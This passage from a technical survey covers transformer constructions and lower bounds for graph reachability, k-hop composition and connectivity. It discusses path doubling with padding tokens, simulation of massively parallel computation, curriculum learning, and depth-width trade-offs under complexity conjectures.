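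For *k* a power of two, log₂ *k* + 1 layers are enough. Each element of each input permutation has its own token. In layer 1, the token for element *j* of permutation *i* attends to the token for element πᵢ(*j*) and copies σᵢ(πᵢ(*j*)), which completes one hidden and one visible step. Each later layer joins two stretches of equal length, as before. The width is *kN*(3 + log₂ *k*), or 560 for *k* = 16 and *N* = 5. It cannot stay constant, because the weights must store the hidden permutations, which alone take about *kN* log₂ *N* bits.

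To show how hard the task is to learn, Wang and colleagues consider statistical query learners, which cannot see individual examples and can only request the average of a function over all examples, which they receive with limited accuracy. Gradient descent is similar because it follows an average over examples. Any such learner that gets only *k*-fold examples needs either exponentially many queries in *k* or exponentially high accuracy. By the usual rule for converting accuracy into sample size, that means exponential computing time or exponentially many examples. A learner with unlimited computing power would need only about *kN* examples, ignoring logarithmic factors.

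Learning is difficult because partial knowledge does not improve accuracy. If a learner has every hidden permutation right except one, which it has guessed at random, its final answers will be correct about once in *N* times. This is no better than pure guessing, so nothing indicates that the learner was close. Adding layers does not help, because the bound applies to every architecture.

*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) points out that hardness results like this bound usually concern the worst function in a class, and may leave open how hard one particular function is to learn. *On the Statistical Query Complexity of Learning Semiautomata* (2025) uses older work on parity to show a similar difficulty for finite-state machines. Statistical query learners cannot efficiently learn all machines with 2*N* + 1 states from random binary strings of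 length *N*, because such machines can compute the parity of any subset of the bits, and a learner gets no signal until it has identified the whole subset.

Training on easier examples first removes the obstacle. Wang and colleagues prove that gradient descent can learn the task from *k*⁴*N*⁶ examples, up to constants and logarithmic factors, if training goes through stages with chains of length 1, then 2, then 4 and so on up to *k*. Each stage trains one layer. Once a layer can follow chains of length *r*, the next layer only needs to learn where to find the second half of a chain of length 2*r*. Because the bound is polynomial in *k* and *N*, doubling *k* multiplies it by roughly 16, whereas it would square a bound such as *N* to the power *k*.

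Wang and colleagues prove the same guarantee for training on all the chain lengths at once, without explicit stages. Until a layer has learned something, its attention is uniform and passes on no useful signal, so the layers above it receive essentially no gradient. The layers therefore still learn in order, one per step.

The proofs cover a simplified transformer with attention only and no causal mask. They also fix the matrices that determine what each layer copies and where it stores the result, and give each chain length its own output, which reads from the matching layer. The model still has to learn where to attend, but each layer's role is set before training.

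In experiments with this set-up, a five-layer model learned 16-fold composition in stages, and a four-layer model learned 8-fold composition from a mixture. Wang and colleagues also trained a more standard transformer on 4-fold composition, with the usual element-wise networks and nothing fixed in advance. It succeeded with 100,000 examples of 1-, 2- and 4-fold composition, but failed when all its examples were 4-fold.

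Work from 2026 follows this recipe. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) trains a five-layer model on only two hops, and even so, the target answer in about half the examples is the end of the first hop. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) trains models that repeat their layers to chain together facts stored in their weights. Training starts with single facts and two-hop questions, then adds longer chains one hop at a time, each only after the model reaches 95% accuracy on unseen questions of the previous length.

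## Constructions for whole graphs

In a graph that forks, one pointer per token is no longer enough, so a transformer must store sets of reachable vertices. Merrill and Sabharwal spread the full path-doubling table across a very large number of narrow tokens. Sanford and colleagues use fewer, wider tokens and run an algorithm from distributed computing research that never builds the full table.

### A token for every pair and every triple

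Merrill and Sabharwal store the table entry for each pair of vertices (*i*, *j*) at that pair's token in the adjacency matrix. After these *n*² tokens, the input has *n*³ padding tokens, one for each triple (*i*, *k*, *j*), that check whether *k* works as a midpoint between *i* and *j*. The input ends with *s* copies of one special token and *t* copies of another, where *s* and *t* are the numbers of the source and target vertices.

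The model has 17 initial layers, a block of two layers that it runs ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ times, and one final layer. The same weights work for graphs of every size. The width is constant, but the number of bits per coordinate grows with log *n*.

The initial layers determine which pair or triple each token represents. Padding tokens are blank, so only their positions identify them. Layer 1 counts tokens by averaging. One head attends equally to all *N* tokens, with a value of 1 at matrix tokens and 0 elsewhere, so it returns *n*²/*N*. Another also attends equally to all tokens but has a value of 1 only at the first, so it returns 1/*N*. The ratio of the two results is *n*², and similar averages give *n*, *s* and *t*.

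Layers 2 to 16 turn positions into coordinates by division. Counting from 0, the matrix token for (*i*, *j*) is at position *in* + *j*, so dividing its position by *n* gives *i* as the quotient and *j* as the remainder. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that seven transformer layers can divide numbers no larger than the token's own position. Each position that is a multiple of *n* first finds its quotient. Every other position copies the quotient of the nearest multiple to its left, then finds its remainder by counting the tokens since that multiple. Padding tokens have three coordinates and need two divisions in a row, which accounts for 14 of the 15 layers.

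Layer 17 fills in the table for paths of at most one edge. The proof in the paper's appendix appears to contain two slips here. It requires both an edge from *i* to *j* and *i* = *j*, although the recurrence needs only one of these conditions, and it numbers the looped layers as if eight layers came before them instead of 17.

### One pass through the loop

The first looped layer updates the padding tokens. Token (*i*, *k*, *j*) uses one head to attend to matrix token (*i*, *k*) and another to attend to (*k*, *j*). It copies both entries, and its element-wise network stores a yes if both are yes.

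The second looped layer updates the matrix tokens. Token (*i*, *j*) attends equally to the *n* padding tokens that have *i* as their first coordinate and *j* as their last. The average it receives is the fraction of midpoints that connect *i* to *j*, which is 0 if there are none and at least 1/*n* otherwise. The element-wise network can therefore separate the two cases with a threshold of 1/(2*n*).

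In this example, the graph is 1→2→3, with vertex 1 as the source and vertex 3 as the target. The input has 40 tokens: 9 matrix tokens, 27 padding tokens and 4 tokens for the source and target. The model has 17 + 2 × 2 + 1 = 22 layers. Before the loop, the table has a yes for (1, 2), (2, 3) and each vertex paired with itself. The table below shows what the padding tokens for (1, 3) and (3, 1) do in the first pass through the loop.

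| Padding token | First head copies | Second head copies | Stored result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 3) | (1, 1): yes | (1, 3): no | no |
| (1, 2, 3) | (1, 2): yes | (2, 3): yes | yes |
| (1, 3, 3) | (1, 3): no | (3, 3): yes | no |
| (3, 1, 1) | (3, 1): no | (1, 1): yes | no |
| (3, 2, 1) | (3, 2): no | (2, 1): no | no |
| (3, 3, 1) | (3, 3): yes | (3, 1): no | no |

Matrix token (1, 3) then attends to the top three padding tokens with a weight of 1/3 each. The average is 1/3, which is above the threshold of 1/6, so its entry changes to yes. Token (3, 1) receives an average of 0, so its entry stays no. The second pass changes nothing, because the longest path has only two edges. In the final layer, the last token of the input attends to matrix token (1, 3) and outputs yes.

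A looped layer writes to the same coordinates of a token's vector on every pass. Because the layer adds its output to the values already there, results from successive passes would accumulate. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore have each looped layer add the new entry minus the old one, which leaves only the new entry. A model with separate layers could avoid the problem by writing each result to different coordinates.

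The construction also needs both causal and unmasked attention heads. The division step uses causal heads because it must locate the nearest multiple to the left of each token. In the second looped layer, matrix tokens attend to padding tokens that come after them, which a causal mask blocks. An ordinary language model cannot run the construction as it stands.

Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues (2024) state in *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* that a causally masked model can simulate an unmasked one with the same number of layers *L* if the padding grows to about *L* times the original input length. One way is to give each layer its own copy of all the tokens, placed to the right of the previous copy. Merrill and Sabharwal's input has about 2.1 million tokens for 128 vertices, so 32 copies would have about 68 million.

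### Attention layers as rounds of messages

Sanford and colleagues start from massively parallel computation (MPC), a theoretical model of computer clusters that run frameworks such as MapReduce. The input is spread over many machines, each with memory for only *s* words of about log *N* bits each. In each round, every machine can perform any computation on its own memory and then send messages to other machines. No machine may send or receive more than *s* words per round. The model measures an algorithm by its number of rounds, regardless of how much computation each machine does.

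We can view a transformer in the same way, with a token for each machine and an attention layer for each round. Sanford and colleagues prove that *R* + 1 layers are enough to simulate any deterministic *R*-round MPC algorithm. They build each machine's computation into the functions that produce its token's queries, keys and values, so the only hard part is delivering the messages.

In MPC, a machine can send a different message to each recipient, and every message arrives intact. In an attention head, each token has only one value vector for all recipients, and a token that attends to several others receives an average of their vectors. A sender therefore has to pack all its messages into one vector, and a recipient has to extract its own messages from the average. Sanford and colleagues' routing lemma shows that a single layer can do this, using two techniques.

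The first is sparse averaging, in which each sending token lists its recipients, and each recipient receives the unweighted average of the vectors from the tokens that listed it. One head can do this with about *s* log *N* extra coordinates, which encode the lists so that a recipient's attention scores are higher for tokens that listed it than for tokens that did not.

Redundant encoding then makes it possible to read messages from the average. The sender's vector consists of many slots, each with room for one message, the names of its sender and recipient, and a marker set to 1. A fixed table assigns a set of slots to every possible pair of sender and recipient. The sender copies each message into all the slots assigned to the message's sender and recipient, but leaves a slot blank if two of its own messages would go there.

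Suppose token 7 receives messages from tokens 2 and 5, so averaging halves every number. If only token 2 has filled a slot, the slot's marker arrives as 1/2, and doubling the contents restores the message. If both tokens have filled it, the marker is 1 and the contents are an unusable mixture. If neither has, the marker is 0. Token 7 can compute the number of senders from the markers, because the smallest non-zero marker is always 1 divided by that number. It keeps the messages with this marker value and discards any addressed to other tokens.

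This works only if each message has at least one slot to itself. A recipient may have *s* senders with *s* messages each, so up to *s*² messages may need separate slots. Sanford and colleagues consider a random table that assigns each slot to each pair with probability 1/(*s*² + 1). They show that with about 24*s*⁴ ln *N* slots, at least one such table gives each message in any set of *s*² its own slot. The width is therefore of order *s*⁴ log *N*, times the message length. For messages of different lengths, they use about log log *N* heads, each covering a range of lengths, which keeps the total width at order *s*⁴ log *N*.

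The bound is useful only for enormous inputs. With a million tokens and machines that hold ten words each, it gives a width of about 3.3 million slots, more than the number of tokens. At that width, a single token could collect the whole input and solve any problem by itself, because the theory doesn't limit what a token can compute. Sanford and colleagues note that the result is therefore informative only if *s* grows more slowly than *N*^(1/4).

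### Finding components by merging vertices

To identify connected components, Sanford and colleagues use an algorithm from Coy and Czumaj's *Deterministic Massively Parallel Connectivity* (2021), which removes the randomness from an earlier algorithm by Behnezhad and colleagues. The resulting transformer works on any undirected graph with O(*N*) vertices and edges whose components all have diameter at most *D*. (O(*x*) means at most a constant times *x* for large inputs.) It has depth O(log *D*) and width O(*N*^ε), for any constant ε between 0 and 1. The input is a list of edges, without padding. Other algorithms by Coy and Czumaj give transformers of the same depth that find spanning forests, which connect each component with as few edges as possible.

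As in path doubling, vertices in this algorithm link to their neighbours' neighbours, which roughly halves distances in each step. However, the total memory is only proportional to the size of the graph, so most vertices can't store everything they reach. Each vertex therefore has a budget that limits its number of links. Once enough vertices have used up their budgets, the algorithm selects a small set of leaders so that each of these vertices is either a leader or linked to one, and merges those that aren't leaders into a leader they link to. Fewer vertices then share the same memory, so the leaders move up a level and receive larger budgets. In the end, each component has shrunk to one vertex, whose number serves as the component's label.

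Merging saves a lot of space. An edge list for a line of a million vertices has about 2 million tokens, whereas Merrill and Sabharwal's construction would need 10¹⁸ padding tokens. But merging works only in undirected graphs, where all vertices in a component can reach one another and one leader can represent them. In a directed graph with an edge from *u* to *v*, merging the two would wrongly imply that *v* can reach everything *u* can.

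The transformer's stated depth is derived from Coy and Czumaj's algorithm, which takes O(log *D* + log log *n*) rounds. Sanford and colleagues omit the log log *n* term without explaining why. The omission does not change the order of growth when *D* is at least log *n* (about 20 for a million vertices), because log *D* is then at least log log *n*. For smaller diameters, the term can matter, because it makes the bound grow with the size of the graph even when *D* is fixed.

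The term appears to come from the number of levels. *Improved Deterministic Connectivity in Massively Parallel Computation* (2022), which refines Coy and Czumaj's method, puts the highest level at O(log log *n*). This would follow if each level raised the budget to a fixed power, for example from *b* to *b*^1.25. The paper sets the starting budget to a fixed power of the ratio of edges to vertices, so a graph with more edges per vertex starts with larger budgets.

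Spare memory could presumably serve the same purpose as extra edges. Coy and Czumaj assume total memory proportional to the graph's size, but the transformer simulation allows *N*^(1+γ) total words for a small constant γ. If budgets start at a fixed power of *n*, they reach *n* after a constant number of levels, so the extra term becomes a constant. The transformer result is therefore probably correct as stated, with a hidden constant that depends on ε.

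Balliu, Latypov and Maus (2022), in *Optimal Deterministic Massively Parallel Connectivity on Forests*, call it a major open question whether a deterministic algorithm can avoid the log log *n* term without spare memory. They found one that takes O(log *D*) rounds, but only for forests, which are graphs without cycles.

### Shortest paths and classes of tasks

Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues extended the MPC approach to many other graph problems. They needed a simulation with smaller width, because the known O(log *N*)-round MPC algorithms for shortest paths and directed reachability use more than √*N* words of memory per machine. The earlier simulation's width grows as the fourth power of that memory, so it would exceed *N*².

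The simulation limits how many other machines each machine can exchange messages with in a round. Each message travels through intermediate machines, first to any machine in the recipient's large group, then to one in the recipient's smaller group, and so on until it reaches the recipient. If machine memory is *N*^δ, a width of *N*^δ′ is enough for any δ′ greater than δ.

The depth remains proportional to the number of MPC rounds, but the constant grows with the inverse square of the gap between δ′ and δ. For a gap of 0.1, the bound multiplies the number of layers by at least 1,600, and then by a further unspecified constant. Statements such as "depth O(log *N*)" therefore give little information about real models with tens of layers.

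Two of the classes in the hierarchy contain problems that depend on long paths. Parallelizable tasks are complete for L and equivalent to undirected connectivity, in the sense that an MPC algorithm can convert one into the other in a constant number of rounds. Search tasks are complete for NL and equivalent, in the same sense, to finding shortest paths. The table below gives the theorems for both classes and for two kinds of easier task. *N* is the input length without padding.

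| Tasks | Depth | Width | Padding tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval: number of vertices or edges, number of neighbours of a vertex, presence of an edge | 1 | O(log *N*) | none |
| Counting triangles | O(log log *N*) | O(*N*^ε), any ε > 0 | none, or O(α*N*^(1−ε)) if α is at least of order *N*^ε |
| Parallelizable: undirected connectivity, cycle detection, planarity, minimum spanning forest, two-colourability | O(log *N*) | O(*N*^ε), any ε > 0 | O(*N*^(4−ε′)), for any ε′ between 0 and ε |
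| Parallelizable, with greater width | O(log *N*) | O(*N*^ε), ε > 1/2 | none |
| Search: shortest path, diameter, directed reachability, directed cycle detection | O(log *N*) | O(*N*^ε), ε > 1/2 | none |

In the second row, α is the smallest number of forests that can cover all the graph's edges. Sparse graphs have a small α, so they need no padding. The number of triangles depends only on vertices that are directly joined, which may be why so few layers suffice.

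The padding in the third row comes from converting other parallelizable tasks into connectivity, which can take much more memory than the original graph. Undirected connectivity itself needs no padding even at small width, thanks to the merging algorithm. (The short version of the theorem in the paper's main text lists the option with padding twice by mistake. The formal version gives both options.)

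The wide models rely on a general result about circuits. L and NL both lie in NC², the class of problems that circuits with two-input gates can solve in depth proportional to (log *N*)² with a polynomial number of gates. An MPC algorithm with more than √*N* words per machine can evaluate such a circuit in O(log *N*) rounds. This approach works for all the search tasks, but the transformer evaluates a circuit instead of running a graph algorithm designed for them.

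In 2024, Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues left open whether a narrower model could solve search tasks in logarithmic depth with padding. Merrill and Sabharwal's 2025 construction seems to settle the question, because it solves directed reachability, a search task, at constant width with *n*³ padding tokens. Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues had already proved that a solution to one search task can be adapted to any other with a constant number of extra layers and O(*N*³) more padding tokens. The two papers use different input formats, but a padding token for each pair of vertices could look up the matching edge in an edge list in one layer.

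One can also adapt the loop directly to compute shortest paths. Matrix tokens would store distances instead of yes-or-no entries, and each padding token would add the two distances it copies. If the attention score falls as the sum rises, hard attention makes matrix token (*i*, *j*) select the midpoint with the smallest sum. This is the min-plus version of path doubling, and it needs the same number of passes as reachability.

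### The three designs side by side

The following table compares the two connectivity constructions with the one for search tasks. Only Merrill and Sabharwal give an exact number of layers.

| | Merrill and Sabharwal | Sanford and colleagues | Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | reachability for one pair | connected components | any search task |
| Graphs | directed or undirected | undirected | directed or undirected |
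| Input | adjacency matrix, *n*² tokens | edge list, *N* tokens | any fixed encoding, *N* tokens |
| Depth | 2⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 18 | O(log *D*) | O(log *N*) |
| Width | constant | O(*N*^ε), any ε > 0 | O(*N*^ε), ε > 1/2 |
| Padding tokens | *n*³ | none | none |
| Attention | hard, with causal and unmasked heads | softmax, unmasked | softmax, unmasked |
| Weights | shared between passes and graph sizes | separate for each layer | separate for each layer |
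| Element-wise computation | ordinary small networks | arbitrary functions | arbitrary functions |

Like the *k*-hop construction, the two MPC-based designs allow unrestricted computation within each token, and the theorems do not limit the size of the network needed for it. Merrill and Sabharwal use only networks with one hidden layer, but they change the standard architecture in one way, letting each layer select certain coordinates before it normalises the vector.

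### From hard attention to rounded softmax

Hard attention is the main idealisation in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction. Softmax can imitate it only with a scaling factor that grows as the gap between the best and second-best scores shrinks. The construction encodes a number *x* as a vector in the direction of (*x*, 1), so vectors for large numbers are almost parallel. When the query is vertex 128, the score for vertex 127 is only about two billionths below a perfect match. Softmax would need a factor in the billions to separate the two vertices.

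Rounding makes this worse, because 32-bit numbers near 1 are spaced about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so the two vertices would get the same score. The theory avoids this problem by letting the number of bits grow with log *n*. The constructions based on MPC also assume numbers with a multiple of log *N* bits, which is enough for softmax to reproduce hard attention exactly after rounding.

Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, use greater width instead of higher precision. They write each position in binary, with one coordinate per bit, and restrict the numbers a token stores to −1, 0 and 1. The highest attention score before scaling then exceeds the next highest by at least 1/√*d*, where *d* is the length of the key vector and grows only logarithmically with context length. A moderate scaling factor is therefore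 enough to bring softmax close to hard attention.

To correct the remaining errors, Brösamle and Eckstein add a small network after each attention step. It moves any value within 1/4 of −1, 0 or 1 back to that number, so errors do not build up from layer to layer. These networks double the number of layers. They calculate that the common 16-bit format bfloat16 is precise enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens. Brösamle and Eckstein prove this for regular languages and for simulating general computers with chain of thought, but not for graph connectivity.

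The looped layers for reachability could probably be treated the same way. Writing vertex numbers in binary would keep the scores of different vertices clearly apart. The second looped layer would need a change, because it averages over *n* midpoints and the clean-up network would turn a result of 1/*n* into 0. If the padding token's yes or no counted towards its score, the head would select a working midpoint whenever one exists, and the result would be exactly 0 or 1. The width would then grow with log *n*, and each maximum graph size would need its own weights.

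Brösamle and Eckstein also tested whether precision limits trained models. They trained small transformers to solve Sudokus by writing out the steps of a depth-first search, which tries one option at a time and backtracks from dead ends. Six-layer models failed on solutions that needed close to 16,384 tokens, even though their training data included solutions of that length. Using 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers made no visible difference, but adding two layers fixed the failures. This result concerns chain of thought, not search within a single forward pass.

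Attention also requires many comparisons between tokens. For 2.1 million tokens, standard attention computes about 4.5 × 10¹² scores per head in each layer, although each padding token needs only two entries in the first looped layer. Sanford and colleagues suspected that their message routing depends on comparing all pairs and might not work with an approximation that needs less computation. *Fast attention mechanisms* shows that one such approximation, which searches approximately for the keys nearest to each query, can still simulate MPC algorithms. The paper uses the same mechanism for the *k*-hop task.

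## Lower bounds on depth, and what can replace it

In all the constructions for long paths, the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the path length or of the graph's size. Nobody has proved that reachability needs that many. If TC0 does not contain L, a fixed number of layers is too few, but the number might still grow far more slowly than the logarithm, for example like log log *n*. Sanford and colleagues argue against this possibility for models of limited width, assuming a conjecture about parallel computers.

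### One cycle or two

The conjecture concerns the problem of telling whether an undirected graph is a single cycle through all *N* vertices or two separate cycles of *N*/2 vertices each, when the vertices are numbered in no particular order. Any method that decides whether a graph is connected also solves this problem, since only the single cycle is connected.

Counting vertices, edges or neighbours cannot distinguish one cycle of *N* vertices from two cycles of *N*/2, because both graphs have *N* vertices and *N* edges, and every vertex has two neighbours. Information about the area around a vertex helps only if it reaches far enough. After *l* rounds of path doubling, it covers everything within a distance of 2ˡ. If *N* is 128, four rounds cover the 16 vertices on either side, which together with the vertex itself form a line of 33 in both graphs. Only in round 5 do the two ends of the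 line meet on a 64-vertex cycle. With a million vertices, this takes 18 rounds.

Sanford and colleagues state the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture for massively parallel computation (MPC). If each machine has room for *N*^δ words, for some constant δ below 1, then any method needs Ω(log *N*) rounds to tell one cycle from two. (Ω(*x*) means at least a constant times *x* for large inputs.) The bound is conjectured to hold for any polynomial number of machines, whatever each machine computes between rounds. The limit on memory is essential, because a machine with room for all *N* edges could collect them in one or two rounds and count the cycles by itself.

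The growing neighbourhoods make the conjecture plausible but do not prove it. An MPC machine could collect edges from all over the graph, rather than searching outwards from a vertex, and combine them in a way nobody has thought of.

### From transformers back to parallel algorithms

The constructions based on MPC turn parallel algorithms into transformers. Sanford and colleagues also prove that MPC machines can simulate a transformer with a constant number of rounds per layer. A very shallow transformer for connectivity would therefore yield a very fast MPC algorithm for the cycle puzzle, which would refute the conjecture.

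The simulation has one machine for each token, which computes that token's query, key and value. It also has one machine for each pair of tokens, about *N*² in all, which computes that pair's attention score. Each token's vectors have to reach *N* of the pair machines, but no machine can send that much in one round, so additional machines pass the copies along.

Suppose there are a million tokens with vectors of 1,000 numbers, and each machine can hold about 31,600 words. A machine can then send about 31 copies of a vector per round. If every recipient does the same, the copies reach about a million machines in four rounds. The weighted values can return through a similar tree that adds them up on the way. Each token's machine then applies the element-wise network.

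In general, suppose the width times the number of heads is at most *N*^δ and each machine holds *N*^δ′ words, where δ < δ′ < 1. One layer then takes O(1/(δ′ − δ)) rounds, which does not depend on *N*, so a model of depth *L* takes O(*L*) rounds. Under the conjecture, *L* must therefore be at least a constant times log *N*. The simulation uses about *N*² machines, so a weaker conjecture about algorithms with only enough machines to store the graph would not support this conclusion.

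For connectivity, Sanford and colleagues state the result in terms of the largest diameter *D* that a component may have. They require *D* ≥ *N*^ε for some constant ε between 0 and 1. With *m* for the width and *H* for the number of heads, the result is:

if *mH* = O(*D*^(1−ε)), then *L* = Ω(log *D*)

The limit on width depends on *D* because a graph of diameter *D* can be as simple as one cycle of about 2*D* vertices, and a single token with room for the whole cycle could solve the problem by itself. The result also requires *D* ≥ *N*^ε, so it does not apply when diameters grow only like (log *N*)², and it does not show that O(log *D*) layers are the minimum for graphs of small diameter.

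The corresponding result for the *k*-hop task covers models with a causal mask. If *k* is even and grows like *N*^ξ, for a constant ξ of at most 1/2, and *mH* = O(*k*^(1−ε)), then the depth is Ω(log *k*), again under the conjecture. The last condition requires the width to be smaller than the number of hops. The models that Sanford and colleagues trained had a width of at least 128 and followed at most 16 hops, so the theorem does not apply to them.

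Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues extended the lower bound to all the tasks they call parallelizable, such as cycle detection and two-colourability. It also applies to directed reachability, because entering each edge in both directions turns an undirected graph into a directed one. None of these bounds gives a minimum number of layers for a particular graph. They leave the constant in front of the logarithm open, and the simulation makes that constant smaller as the width approaches its limit.

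### Why nobody has proved the conjecture

Sanford et al. take the conjecture from earlier work on parallel computing, including Roughgarden et al. (2018) and Ghaffari et al. (2019). Proving it would require overcoming an obstacle from circuit theory that is not specific to transformers.

In a circuit whose gates have two inputs each, a gate depends on at most 2^*d* values *d* levels down. A machine that holds *N*^δ words can therefore collect all the values that a gate depends on from δ log₂ *N* levels down, and evaluate those levels in one round. With a million inputs and δ = 1/2, that is about ten levels and 1,000 values. A circuit with 100 levels would take ten such rounds, times a constant factor for delivering the values.

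For problems in NC1, such circuits need depth proportional to log *N*, so MPC can solve all these problems in a constant number of rounds, given polynomially many machines. A proof that the cycle puzzle needs more than a constant number of rounds would therefore show that the puzzle is outside NC1. Since the puzzle is a special case of undirected connectivity, which is in L, the proof would also separate NC1 from L, which complexity theorists have not yet done.

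The cycle conjecture is the stronger of the two assumptions behind the depth bounds. TC0 lies inside NC1, so by the same reasoning, if the conjecture is true, TC0 does not contain L. The conjecture also gives the stronger conclusion about depth.

### Width instead of depth

The conditions on width in these theorems suggest that a wider model might need fewer layers. Merrill and Sabharwal proved a limit on this trade-off, which is that a fixed-depth model stays within TC0 even with polynomial width. Their theorem assumes that a machine with logarithmic memory can compute the weights for each input length, which rules out weights that encode answers to hard problems. If TC0 does not contain L, a fixed-depth model that meets this assumption would need a width that grows faster than any polynomial to solve reachability.

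*Depth-Width Tradeoffs in Algorithmic Reasoning of Graph Tasks with Transformers* (Yehudai, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) solves the cycle puzzle with only two layers of attention and a width proportional to the number of vertices *n*. Each input token holds one vertex's row of the adjacency matrix. Since the graph has only *n* edges, attention can gather all of them at one token, where the element-wise network computes the answer.

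A general graph may have about *n*² edges, too many for a single token of this width. Yehudai and colleagues first compress each row of the adjacency matrix with a linear projection to a vector whose length is a power of log *n*. This loses information, but a 2012 algorithm by Ahn and colleagues can still determine connectivity from the compressed rows, using O(*n* log³ *n*) memory in total. For *n* = 1,000, log³ *n* is about 1,000, so this saves memory over the full matrix only on much larger graphs.

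The two results are compatible because they allow different element-wise networks. In Merrill and Sabharwal's model, as in ordinary transformers, this network has a single hidden layer. Yehudai and colleagues count only attention layers and let the network be arbitrarily large. They point out that their result and the TC0 bound together imply that this network must itself be very deep or very wide. It could run path doubling internally, using a few of its own layers per round. This would take at least as many sequential steps, but they would happen inside one token instead of between tokens.

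The table compares what the different models need for connectivity.

| Element-wise computation | Width | Attention layers | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | any polynomial in the input length | no fixed number is enough | TC0 does not contain L |
| Arbitrary | width times heads O(*D*^(1−ε)), with *D* ≥ *N*^ε | Ω(log *D*) | one-versus-two-cycle conjecture |
| Arbitrary | *n* times a power of log *n* | a constant number is enough | none |

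The last row does not contradict the cycle conjecture either, since the conjecture excludes machines that can hold the whole graph. But it shows how sensitive the conditional bound is to width. Yehudai and colleagues defend large widths as realistic for graph data. The average graph in commonly used datasets, many of them molecular, has fewer than 40 vertices, while typical models have a width of more than 64. In their experiments, wide shallow models were about as accurate as deeper ones and ran faster. But a language model that reads a graph with a million edges has far too little width to hold the graph at one token.

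Yehudai and colleagues also found a task on which a narrow model gains little from logarithmic depth. The model must detect whether a directed graph contains two vertices with edges in both directions between them. For models that add each layer's output to the old vector, they prove without any conjecture that

*mpHL* = Ω(*n*)

where *p* is the number of bits per coordinate. If the width is √*n* and the number of heads and the precision grow only logarithmically, the depth must be close to √*n*. This may seem strange for a task that involves only pairs of neighbours. The reason is that each token starts with an entire row of the matrix, and the model has to compare about *n*² bits through narrow channels. If every entry had its own token, as in Merrill and Sabharwal's layout, the token for (*i*, *j*) could simply look up the one for (*j*, *i*).

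### Blank tokens and written steps

Padding tokens let a model do more work in parallel but don't add layers. In MPC terms, they are extra machines, and the cycle conjecture already allows any polynomial number of machines. Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues therefore prove, assuming the conjecture, that connectivity still needs Ω(log *N*) layers when a model of limited width has polynomially many padding tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal's TC0 theorem covers padding as well as width.

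Padding can still help below this limit. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) claims in its title that blank tokens let fixed-depth models solve some problems they otherwise could not. For reachability, however, padding works only when combined with depth, as in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction.

Chain of thought adds sequential steps, but logarithmically many are not enough to replace depth. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a fixed-depth model that writes O(log *n*) tokens still solves only problems in TC0. Kolaitis and Sengupta list the same limit for models with softmax attention and logarithmic precision.

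Logarithmically many tokens add little because, with a fixed vocabulary, there are only polynomially many texts of that length. A circuit can check all of them in parallel and keep the one in which every token is what the model would have written at that point. In a graph with a million vertices, writing the number of a single vertex in binary already takes 20 tokens. Logarithmically many extra layers add much more, since each layer updates the vectors at all tokens, while each written step adds only one token.

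For the *k*-hop task, Sanford and colleagues prove a lower bound on written steps that needs no conjecture. A one-layer model must either write at least *k* tokens or satisfy

*mHp* = Ω(*N*/*k*⁶)

Writing a number of tokens proportional to *k* is also enough, because the model can follow one pointer per step. A deeper model without written steps needs only about log₂ *k* layers. The bound is weak unless the input is very long. For *k* = 16, *k*⁶ is about 17 million, so an input of 100 tokens is far too short for the bound to require 16 written steps. Sanford and colleagues leave open the case of more than one layer. A related result in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) is that repeatedly composing functions by chain of thought can take a number of written tokens proportional to √*N*.

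In a graph with forks, a model can write out a depth-first search. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) constructs a two-layer transformer that does this, writing down every vertex it moves to, including when it backs up from a dead end. The search moves forward into each vertex after the first at most once and backs out of it at most once, so it makes at most 2(*N* − 1) moves on a graph of *N* vertices. For 128 vertices, this means up to 254 written tokens, compared with 32 layers in one forward pass of Merrill and Sabharwal's construction. The two-layer transformer's width must grow in proportion to *N*, up to a logarithmic factor, so that it can keep track of the vertices it has visited.

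### Proofs for a single layer

Most known lower bounds that do not depend on a conjecture concern a single layer. Their proofs typically divide the input between two people. In an attention head, each person's part of the input affects the result at the final token only through a weighted sum of values and the total of the weights, so one person can send the other everything that matters in a short message. If the task requires a long message, the layer must have many heads, many coordinates or high precision.

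Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues use an argument of this kind to show that, for a single layer to solve connectivity, shortest paths or cycle detection, its width multiplied by its number of heads must be at least proportional to *N*, up to logarithmic factors. They regard the result as less general than the TC0 bound but note that it holds for very simple graphs.

Ma and Sojoudi prove a larger bound for a task that seems trivial. The input lists the edges of a directed graph, followed by a vertex with exactly one outgoing edge. The model must output the vertex that edge points to. For a graph with *M* edges, one layer needs *Hdp* = Ω(*M*), where *d* is the width. On dense graphs this bound is proportional to *N*², but with two layers O(*N* log *N*) is enough.

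The difference comes from the layout, in which the two ends of an edge are separate tokens. If each edge were a single token, one lookup would be enough. Here, the token for the far end doesn't include the vertex where its edge starts. With two layers, the first can copy the starting vertex to the next token and the second can look up the match. With one layer, the final token has to find the answer among values that don't yet include the starting vertex. In the proof, one person holds a long list of bits, encoded in the far-end tokens, and another wants one of those bits, which the choice of starting vertices specifies. Because the first person doesn't know which bit the other wants, they have to send a message about as long as the list.

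Arguments that count bits do not apply to a model with unlimited precision, since one real number could encode the entire input. *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision* (2024) proves a bound for such models by limiting the size of the output network as well as the width. If both grow more slowly than any fixed power of *n*, a one-layer model cannot compose two functions.

### The causal mask and the order of the input

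Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved the first unconditional lower bound for language models with more than one layer. Their proof relies on the causal mask.

The task is to look up values in *L* tables, one after another. The first table, *z*₁, turns a starting value *i*₀ into *i*₁. Every later table also needs a number from a query *w*:

*i*ₗ₊₁ = *z*ₗ₊₁(*w*ₗ, *i*ₗ)

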